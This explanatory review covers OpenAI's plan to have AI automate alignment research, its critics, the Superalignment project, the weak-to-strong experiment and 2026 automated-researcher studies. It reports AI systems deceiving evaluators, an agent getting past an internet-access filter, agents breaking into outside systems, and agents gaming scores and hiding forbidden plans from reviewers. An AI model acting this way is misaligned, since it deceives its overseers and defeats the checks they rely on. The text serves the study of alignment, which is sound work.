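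*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) gives the best reason for not abandoning trial and error. Reasoning without experiments becomes unreliable over many steps because small errors accumulate. If each step in an argument is 95% reliable, a 20-step argument is sound only about 36% of the time. Wentworth's alternative to iteration can therefore fail too, though this doesn't make iteration safe. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* addresses a narrower question, whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar settings and carefully iterate until it accepts correction everywhere. The writer still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

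### The assistant would speed up AI too

Leike raised the spillover problem himself. Most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning research, so an AI that could take it over would be a general-purpose machine learning researcher, which could also be used to make AI more capable. By then, he wrote, an "intelligence explosion" would already have started, with AI speeding up the development of better AI, and people might need a lot of alignment progress very quickly.

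Suppose that people need ten more years at the current pace to learn how to align dangerous AI, and that dangerous AI is five years away.

| Effect of the assistant | Alignment ready after | Dangerous AI after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| Triples the speed of both | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Triples alignment, speeds up capabilities by 20% | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| As above, but nobody can hurry 2 of the 10 years | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

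An assistant that helps alignment and capabilities research equally leaves alignment behind and gives people less time to notice. On these figures, it has to help alignment more than twice as much as capabilities to keep alignment from falling behind. The last row reflects Soares's argument that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time.

Leike replied that people would automate AI research anyway. He found it "incredibly hard to believe" that researchers wouldn't try as soon as they could. In March 2022, he had argued that progress depended mainly on how capable models were, and that if so, working on an alignment assistant wouldn't change the overall pace. By 2026, the leading companies were using their models throughout AI research, as he had predicted.

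Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, thought the reply missed the point. In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he summarised it as "yes it might, but that's going to happen anyway so it's fine". The reply is a good reason to use such systems for alignment once they exist, but it doesn't give grounds to expect that alignment will be finished first. Ladish inferred that Leike must believe either that the alignment tax is very small or that OpenAI will have a large lead and enough discipline to wait, which he found surprisingly optimistic.

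Leike also hoped to make alignment and capabilities research interchangeable. Once AI does much of the work, a company whose alignment methods are inadequate can move computing power from capabilities to alignment. He wrote that this would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop doing something they are excited about. He thought companies would agree to the shift because everyone building AGI wants it aligned with them.

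That incentive competes with others, such as revenue, investors, rivals and the wish to cure diseases. Akash Wasil, who published a critique of the plan in December 2022, estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a narrower count of about 7 people on the scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. Because the same computing power can be used for either kind of work, a company can shift the balance more easily, but it can just as easily leave it unchanged. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* reports that in July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence. Wasil argued that even with a promise like that, someone has to hold back capabilities while the assistants work, which still means asking people to stop.

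Readers of Ladish's critique noticed what Leike's remark implied about the alignment team's influence. One offered a deliberately pessimistic reading that they didn't fully believe. On this reading, the team can't slow the company down, so it is building the means to automate alignment research in case the company's culture changes, perhaps after an alarming incident. The commenter thought this was a bad plan, but possibly one of the best available to people in that position.

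A third reply was that AI help with some tasks would benefit alignment more than mainstream machine learning. Leike expected this of help with basic concepts, which the alignment field still has to sort out, and with choosing projects. Wasil partly agreed, but expected capabilities research to be easier to automate on balance, because it has clear benchmarks and brings in the money for its own computing power. The help that would most favour alignment is also the hardest to accept from an AI, because people find conceptual research the hardest kind to check and Leike himself was wary of letting AI choose projects.

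Finally, Leike suggested that computing power drives AI progress more than ideas do. He cited estimates that the computation used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which improves through research, had doubled every 16 months. That makes about 3.5 doublings a year from computation and 0.75 from research. If an assistant doubled the pace of research alone, overall progress would be only about 18% faster.

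He gave this argument little weight, because the trend might not last and someone might discover a much better kind of model. He was right to be cautious, since another five years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the computation by about 200,000. The argument is also in tension with his hopes for moving computing power to alignment, because the more progress depends on computers, the more a company loses by giving them up.

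### The challenge and its answers

Bensinger's December 2022 post described OpenAI's plan as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky and Soares still wanted companies to publish their plans, because writing a plan down forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can spot inconsistencies and the company can notice when new evidence contradicts its assumptions. They also asked readers to write their own critiques before seeing MIRI's, hoping those critiques would leave MIRI with nothing to add.

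The longest reply in the thread listed the plan's assumptions in 13 points, though its author had deliberately deleted one to show that nobody should treat such a list as complete. According to the commenter, a team that relies on trial and error must assume either that it will almost certainly succeed or that failures will give clear warning. If it uses each model to align the next, it must also assume either that the company can delay the next model or that the current one won't be lethal before the work is done. The commenter saw no evidence that OpenAI could delay capabilities research, and asked which procedures would allow it to.

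The commenter compared the plan to a proof that lists an assumption but has no step that depends on it. The team called robustness and interpretability important, but the plan didn't show where it relied on them. The commenter wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a system for checking them and changing course.

One commenter claimed that AI assistants would help only if people would have had enough time without them. Someone replied that safety-minded companies in the lead might devote a much larger share of their AI labour to alignment than they had of their human labour. The commenter accepted this but doubted, given OpenAI's record, that the company could keep its assistants, or what it learned by building them, out of capabilities research.

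Wasil replied that six things had to go right. OpenAI would have to build the assistant, use it mainly for alignment while slowing capabilities when necessary, judge its proposals, decide when it was safe to build a stronger one, use the result to end the period of acute danger, and know what to do afterwards. He thought the plan dealt adequately only with the first and didn't address the last three at all.

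He was particularly worried about the decision to build a stronger model. A well-meaning researcher might reason that the current assistant has doubled the speed of alignment research, that a slightly larger one might make it ten times faster, and that every model so far has been safe. Each step looks reasonable, and the researcher would be building the more dangerous system for the sake of alignment.

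Søren Elverlin presented his critique to the AISafety.com reading group and published it in January 2023 as *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*. He judged the plan against a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. OpenAI gave no dates or criteria for moving from human feedback to assisted evaluation, or from there to automated research. The missing criteria mattered a great deal to Elverlin because he thought the earlier stages increased the danger and only the last could undo the damage.

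Elverlin then imagined that the alignment team might find that it couldn't judge research written by a deceptive AI, or that it couldn't build a useful assistant that wasn't potentially dangerous. He doubted that the chief executive would agree if the team then asked OpenAI to stop capabilities work.

He also suggested, while admitting that this was speculative, that the company was "alignment-washing" by using "alignment" for things like following instructions. This is the weakest part of his critique. A commenter who had helped to establish the term, evidently Christiano, replied that it had never meant only preventing AI from killing everyone.

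Ladish also asked how the team would recognise a failure that appears only once a model is able to seize power. OpenAI didn't explain this, though its stated aim was to learn precisely how its ideas succeed or why they fail. Ladish feared that researchers would fix the visible faults of language models, declare success and scale up. He would have felt much better about a plan that first used AI assistants to build interpretability tools that could detect deception.

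The critics disagreed about how hard alignment is, but OpenAI could have partly answered nearly all of them by stating which result would count as failure and who could then stop the work. It came closer to doing so in early 2023, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. As *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* notes, he wrote that the balance of benefits and risks from releasing models could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans". He didn't say what would show that it had shifted.

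### Why stopping is hard for an organisation

In March 2023, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* shifted the discussion from the plan to the people carrying it out. Its author, who works at the organisation that runs LessWrong, used the phrase for any plan to align stronger AI with the help of weaker AI, and gave OpenAI's as an example. Such a plan requires a company to go slowly just when its models become most useful.

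The author took the idea of a high-reliability organisation from fields such as nuclear power, where a single mistake can be catastrophic. In a discussion of the post, the author explained that good intentions don't make an organisation reliable in this sense. The LessWrong team liked to move fast and had once broken the site's front page with faulty code. That was embarrassing but harmless, and the same habits would be unacceptable in a company building AGI.

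Training doesn't guarantee the right habits either. A commenter's wife had worked with dangerous viruses in a high-containment laboratory, where staff train for about a month and pass an exam before entering. Even so, people put off replacing the filters in their protective suits and worked through the night to finish experiments. The commenter thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened. An AI company that has released many models without disaster is in the same position.

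Another commenter argued that an organisation can have only one top priority, because any second priority loses when the two conflict. In this commenter's view, a company that puts safety second will compromise it too often, while one that puts safety first may never get far enough to matter. The author thought a small leadership team could manage several priorities, but that staff could probably absorb only one. One reader summarised the post as saying that without a well-planned way to stop, "you're planning to continue into danger".

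The author had no recipe. About eight hours of research into high-reliability organisations hadn't produced a clear model of how they work.

Competition makes stopping harder still. In the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, one participant noted that if a single careful company slows down, a rival with a worse safety plan may overtake it, and so preferred a globally coordinated slowdown. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Michael Dickens (2025) objected to having AI solve alignment at all, arguing that companies with this plan are admitting that they can't solve it themselves and are relying on a technique that nobody has ever used.

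### What OpenAI has adopted since

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, addresses part of the complaint. It defines levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and sets out what the company may do at each level. Under the first version, OpenAI couldn't release a model that was still rated "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one that was still rated "critical". A revision in April 2025 made AI self-improvement one of three main categories, so OpenAI now had a threshold for the ability that makes spillover dangerous.

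But the thresholds concern what a model can do, while most of the critics' questions were about whether the alignment methods work. If Leike's successors found that people couldn't judge AI-written research, that wouldn't put any model over a threshold. The 2025 version also left the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group, and let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Elverlin's question about the chief executive and Wasil's about competitors remained unanswered.

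After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it gave GPT-6 Astra its first "critical" rating for cyberattacks. Under the framework, that rating led to tighter controls rather than a halt. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model, with its full cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers.

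The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

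These pauses count against the most pessimistic critics, who doubted that the company could stop. But it stopped after something had gone wrong outside its control, and the September incident came only 23 days after it had restarted its largest run. As Wentworth would point out, trial and error worked here because the errors were visible and people could recover from them. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company stopped a release based on a result from internal testing. Even so, confidence in new safeguards is a judgment, and the press reports mention no test that would show whether it is justified.

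OpenAI also called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea is close to Leike's 2022 rule that whoever claims a new system is aligned bears the burden of proof.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the August 2022 post asked for something like a safety case, with the technical reason why training InstructGPT had been safe and ideally a probability of disaster below one in a billion. Another participant replied that such caution would be very burdensome for systems at the level of GPT-3 and bring almost no benefit, though developers should become much more conservative as systems improve. The first commenter didn't insist on the number, but wanted developers to make the trade-off explicitly instead of relying on informal intuition. A safety case would meet that request,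 provided that someone other than the people who want to train the model can reject it.

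## What changed when the approach became the Superalignment project in 2023?

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, gave Leike's plan a harder target and a deadline. Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They would lead a new team together, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

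The Superalignment team's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align its successors, one generation at a time.

### What was new

The automated researcher was Leike's alignment MVP from March 2022 under another name. The team still expected RLHF to fail once people couldn't judge a system's work, and wanted AI assistants to help them judge it. Leike said most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He told AXRP that half of the old team's work, aligning OpenAI's current models, had moved to other teams, where more than a hundred people now worked on it. The other half, on problems that didn't exist yet, became Superalignment, with about 20 people.

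The announcement set out what the team would do to align the automated researcher:

- To train it, the team would use AI assistants to help people judge difficult work, and would study how models apply what people teach them to tasks that people can't supervise.
- To validate the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- To test these methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could catch them.

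In 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu had admitted that their plan put too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability. The 2023 plan gave both a specific role in validation. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged in a footnote that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training, which the 2022 post had not discussed. Another footnote set the standard for success as evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety communities.

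Neither announcement named a result that would make OpenAI hold back a more capable model. Leike came closer to naming one in two interviews that summer, with AXRP and with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

### How likely Leike thought success was

Leike told AXRP he was 85% confident that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the team's chance of doing it in four years at 15%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Leike's had no deadline and allowed the plan to change. His figure is therefore better evidence of how tractable he found the problem than of the team's prospects.

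Most of Leike's reasons for optimism came from his December 2022 essay, but he put more weight on language models. A few years earlier, he had expected developers to reach AGI by training agents in games, and those agents might have become very capable without learning much about people. Language models were trained on text about what people think about morality, so developers didn't have to teach them what people want but still had to make them act on it. Leike compared the danger to a competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

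Leike also doubted that pretraining would produce long-term goals early on. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, and models learn simple ways of doing this before complicated ones, such as simulating a person who pursues a goal for years. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people write scientific papers to advance projects and careers, so a model that predicts papers well might pick up long-term goals from them. Leike accepted that this could happen and wanted researchers to measure it.

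Filan also doubted that an assistant limited to small tasks could choose the next experiment, because that seems to require understanding the whole project. Leike answered that developers could describe the larger aim in the prompt and have a person judge at once whether a suggestion looked promising, instead of waiting four years to reward the outcome. This keeps the assistant's training short-term, but it depends on people recognising a good research direction, which is among the harder things to check.

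### What would have counted as failure

Leike gave a rough schedule on the AXRP podcast. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, it should have mostly finished the researcher, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence. He had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be very useful.

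He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal. He wasn't very worried about a miss caused by capable models failing to arrive, since the problem would then be less urgent. The dangerous case was one in which the models were ready but the alignment methods weren't. He told 80,000 Hours that the team should then publish everything it had tried and make the case that "we should all chill out", and that the leading companies would have to work out together whether to slow down.

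Leike worried most about a less clear-cut case. Suppose a company has a system that would earn a billion dollars a week and is probably aligned, but a few experts have doubts. The company waits a week, and the experts run inconclusive tests and ask for another week. Leike thought commercial pressure would grow while the evidence stayed the same. He therefore worried more about measuring how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, because he expected nobody to release a system they knew wanted to take over.

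Asked who would decide, he said OpenAI's non-profit board could refuse a release even when there was a commercial reason for it. He named no measurement that would require the board to refuse.

### Objections to the announcement

A listener of 80,000 Hours asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities even faster than its spending on alignment. Leike replied that the 20% was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had or had ordered at the time, and that people should compare it with earlier spending on alignment, which it exceeded by much more than three times. That didn't answer the listener's question. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. Leike was confident he could get more computing power if he had a good plan for using it.

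He also had a new reply to the worry that an automated researcher would speed up capabilities research too. He told AXRP that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This is true if both fields get the same amount of AI labour. Suppose 10 people work on alignment and 100 on capabilities, and each group gains AI workers equivalent to 1,000 people. Alignment would then have 1,010 workers to capabilities' 1,100, instead of a tenth as many.

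But the amount of AI labour is proportional to computing power. If alignment gets 20% of the computing power and capabilities research gets the rest, alignment has a quarter as much AI labour as capabilities research. That is slightly below the ratio of 30 to 100 in Wasil's estimate of OpenAI's alignment and capabilities researchers. The promise would therefore have roughly preserved OpenAI's existing balance, or improved it somewhat if the company used much of the remaining computing power to serve customers.

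Another listener asked how the team would check that a solution proposed by AI worked for superintelligence before people had to rely on it. Leike thought the question assumed that someone would press a button and follow the machine's instructions. He expected the first automated researcher to help align only the next model, with people examining and publishing each result. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, wondered whether a few people supervising a million AI workers might lose track of what the AIs were doing. Leike agreed and said this was the problem the project was meant to solve.

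A commenter in an online discussion of the announcement thought that companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years, because if the approach failed, they might build a misaligned AGI or come very close to being able to build one without knowing how to align it. Leike answered the commenter's more specific doubts about debate and recursive reward modeling by saying he had never thought these methods would work at every level of ability, only for long enough to get useful alignment research.

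Christiano agreed with most of Leike's main points but criticised how Leike counted evidence. Leike had listed successes that Christiano would have strongly expected anyway, and had left out things that had not yet worked well.

Christiano was also more wary of training AI on the results of its actions. If people reward good results, the most rewarding action for a capable system may be to seize control of the sensors or computers that record the reward. If people judge only the proposed action, the system loses this opportunity but may be less useful, because it may know things about the action's consequences that its judges don't. Christiano thought neither problem was large in 2023 and that people might get a great deal of research out of AI before the danger became serious. He and Leike disagreed mainly about which precautions to prepare for later.

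### Models that hide their goals

In 2022, Leike's remedy for learned goals was retraining, which doesn't work on a model that behaves well whenever people check. In 2023 he made such models central to the project. He told 80,000 Hours that the team's job was to distinguish a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to, and that the two "look exactly the same when we're looking".

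Leike proposed keeping the methods that check a model separate from the methods that train it, so that the check would be independent. If researchers have a tool that finds signs of plotting inside a model, and they train the model until the tool finds nothing, they may teach it to plot in a form that the tool misses. A later example is the OpenAI model that learned to cheat without writing about it.

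The best tools weren't ready. The team had GPT-4 write explanations of what each of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons responds to. One neuron responded to text about Canada, but most of the explanations weren't very good. Leike thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, though any real insight would help.

He was more confident that lying consistently is difficult, because researchers can ask a model the same question in different ways, erase its memory between answers and compare the answers. To find out how difficult, he wanted to train a model to deceive researchers for a harmless purpose, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. The more hints and help the model needed to avoid detection, the further current systems would be from lying dangerously. He wouldn't train a model to copy itself out of the laboratory,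 because it might succeed.

Filan raised the concern that people who approve of criticisms that merely sound good will train an AI critic to produce more of them, and that the critic's help will then make those people better at looking for the wrong thing. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to test it by checking whether assisted evaluators could catch the models deliberately trained to deceive. It would be informative if the evaluators failed, but success would show only that they can catch the kind of deception people knew how to create. A model that learned to deceive on its own may do it differently.

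### From avoiding generalization to studying it

In December 2022, Leike had wanted developers to avoid relying on generalization, the way a model extends its training to new situations. He told AXRP that generalization to different kinds of task didn't work well in neural networks and was poorly understood. By then Sutskever and Collin Burns, who led the new research on the subject, were asking what researchers could do if they understood it.

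A model can learn different lessons from the same human judgments. If people reward it for code in which they find no bugs, it may learn "don't write bugs" or "don't write bugs that people find". The two rules differ only on the bugs that people miss. InstructGPT had applied its training to German, though it sometimes answered German questions in English. GPT-4 had learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike couldn't explain why InstructGPT's training had carried over and GPT-4's hadn't.

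If researchers could get a model to learn the better lesson, they could train it on questions people can answer and trust its answers to questions people can't, such as whether another system's code contained a hidden flaw. Leike also wanted to train one model this way and another with AI-assisted oversight, then use each to check the other's answers.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team couldn't test this on superhuman models, which didn't exist, so it used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to about ten million times in pretraining computation. Leike, Sutskever and Wu were among the co-authors. For each task, the researchers did the following:

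1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor, and they had it label examples it hadn't seen.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

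share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copies all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, recovers none of it.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | Effect of the most successful simple change |
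|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Improved substantially, most of all for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Rose by about 10–20 points |

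On the language benchmarks, OpenAI changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With this method and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). The method slightly hurt smaller students' performance, and it can help only where the student's own answers are more accurate than the supervisor's labels.

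For chess, the researchers used a small model to train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This is a small-scale version of Leike's plan, in which each model helps train the next. But in early experiments, this method brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on the ChatGPT preferences.

For those preferences, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This made the task more familiar before the student saw any weak labels. The results on preferences were still the weakest, and preferences matter most for the plan because RLHF depends on them. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

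The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which people won't have for superhuman work. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

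Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why real superhuman models might be harder to teach than the students in their experiments. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people think, so they could easily learn to give the answer a person would give. The students had no such practice at imitating small models. Second, the students had read human text that contained much of the knowledge the tests required, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text. An image model pretrained without labels still did much better than its weak supervisor, which was some evidence against the second worry.

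"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" left out reinforcement learning, so it didn't test whether a student used as a reward model would have loopholes like those the Atari agents exploited.

### What later work found

The experiment is now almost three years old, and the GPT-4 family is several generations behind. OpenAI released the experiment's code and offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, but the field of weak-to-strong generalization stayed small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that it had between 2 and 20 full-time researchers.

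Theorists have since explained part of the result. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers derived upper and lower limits on the student's errors in classification tasks. They found that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the objective the student optimises, and warned against training a student for too long on weak labels. For tasks with numerical answers, they proved that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This result depends heavily on those assumptions, since a student can also disagree with its supervisor by making new mistakes.

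Another difficulty is that the two models may make similar mistakes, and the student can correct its supervisor's errors only where it doesn't share them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues argued that capable models err in similar ways and that this undermines AI oversight.

### Leike's plan for combining the methods

Six days after OpenAI announced the weak-to-strong results, Leike published *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight methods, such as recursive reward modeling and debate, use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. They improve human judgments, while weak-to-strong generalization makes better use of judgments that are still imperfect.

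In one of Leike's combinations of AI-assisted oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, people compare a model's answers with help from an AI assistant. Developers then train their most powerful model on these comparisons with the best weak-to-strong method, and use the result as a reward model. Leike pointed out that nobody had yet studied whether such a reward model would stay reliable when another model was optimised against it. In another combination, developers train a model entirely through AI-assisted oversight and use weak-to-strong generalization only to check it.

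The LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* proposes comparing the methods directly. Researchers would hide the correct answers in some field, apply each method as well as they can, and see which gets closest to those answers. The proposal assumes the models aren't scheming, and the post treats models that might be scheming as a fundamentally different case.

By December 2023, Leike thought generalization was worth studying and useful as a check, but he still disliked relying on it alone. He called it a "leap of faith" to trust a model on tasks that nobody can check. He thought a superhuman model would understand when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them.

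His defence against the leap was to check a model's claims for consistency in as many ways as possible. Its answer to a whole problem should match its answers to the parts, and should agree with criticisms written by a copy of itself and with what researchers find when they examine its internals. A model that passes every check is either honest or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes lying harder, and Leike wanted enough of them that even the best existing models couldn't lie successfully. The argument doesn't cover a model that is honestly mistaken in the same way everywhere, and developers would have to add checks at least as fast as models became more capable.

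He also estimated how capable a model these methods would need to align, using pretraining computation as a rough measure of ability. He thought they might align models with up to 10,000 times the computation of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might supply a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might supply another 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other methods would have to supply the remaining 10 to 100. The low ends of these ranges give a total of only 1,000, so at least one factor would have to exceed its minimum to reach 10,000.

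Some evidence supported the factor for judging. With InstructGPT, people's judgments had been worth about 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining computation as their written examples. Leike called the overall figure an educated guess, and nobody had shown that the factors would multiply when developers combined the methods. Leike also warned that a model better than alignment researchers at every relevant task might be more than 10,000 times beyond human level, because models are never equally good at everything.

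He estimated that superintelligence would take more than 10 billion times the computation of a human-level model, far beyond the range of the methods he was describing. The automated researcher would have to find methods that worked at that scale, and he accepted that it might fail or that the problem might be impossible. He expected it to do at least as well as people would, because a company can add copies of it far more easily than it can hire researchers.

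### The end of the project and the new date

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

The team's four years would have ended in mid-2027. OpenAI's current target, given in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 20 months after Leike had hoped to be mostly done with his automated alignment researcher. OpenAI could meet this target with a system that does excellent research on making AI more capable, without anyone knowing whether to trust it, whereas Leike's team had promised to align superintelligence and to convince other researchers that it had done so.

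## Have AI systems done the alignment research the plan expected of them?

In his 2022 plan, Leike predicted that AI systems would produce most alignment research, people would mostly evaluate it, and the next models would be better aligned as a result. People can now partly test this prediction. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he suggested that an automated researcher might persuade doubters by writing papers that specialists consider real progress on their problem, or by discovering something useful about how language models work inside. He thought the automated researcher's most urgent task would be to make "its successor more aligned than itself".

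Researchers tested parts of this prediction in 2026. Most of the favourable results come from the companies that build the models.

### Fixing failures that have a score

Anthropic's researchers started with problems that a test can score. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced particular safety failures, such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. The agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of OpenAI's 2023 experiment. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two people recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

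The gain didn't carry over well. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold to customers, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic used just one simple evaluation in that test, so the method may work better than the result suggests. Anthropic also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular small models and datasets they were given.

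In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and inventing facts. For each failure, they chose a small open model that showed it. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods that all five had tried.
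2. It wrote a short paper proposing a training method, before it had any results.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, the kind of chip that developers use for training.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and posted the result.

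The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test lowers the combined score more than it would with an ordinary average. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If a method makes no improvement on one test, its combined score is zero.

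Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, on Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to make another misbehave over a conversation. Methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise, so the result depended on people having built several good tests.

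### Were the agents better than human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic put the share of the gap closed at 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans.

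The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 5 points, the highest score would overstate its method's quality by about 13 points.

In the other, more informative comparison, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so a researcher's opening idea seems to add little when a reliable score can guide the search. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding GPUs, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

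The improvements came with what Leike calls a performance tax. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But the longer account on its research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten cases probably aren't.

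Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, though some tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a winning method. Claude models did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating and ran the Petri audits, so a shared blind spot could have affected every stage.

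Tests and AI reviewers did most of the reviewing that Leike had expected people to do. One person reading each of the 1,601 proposals for an hour would need about 40 working weeks. People mainly chose the failures and built the tests.

### Aligning a successor

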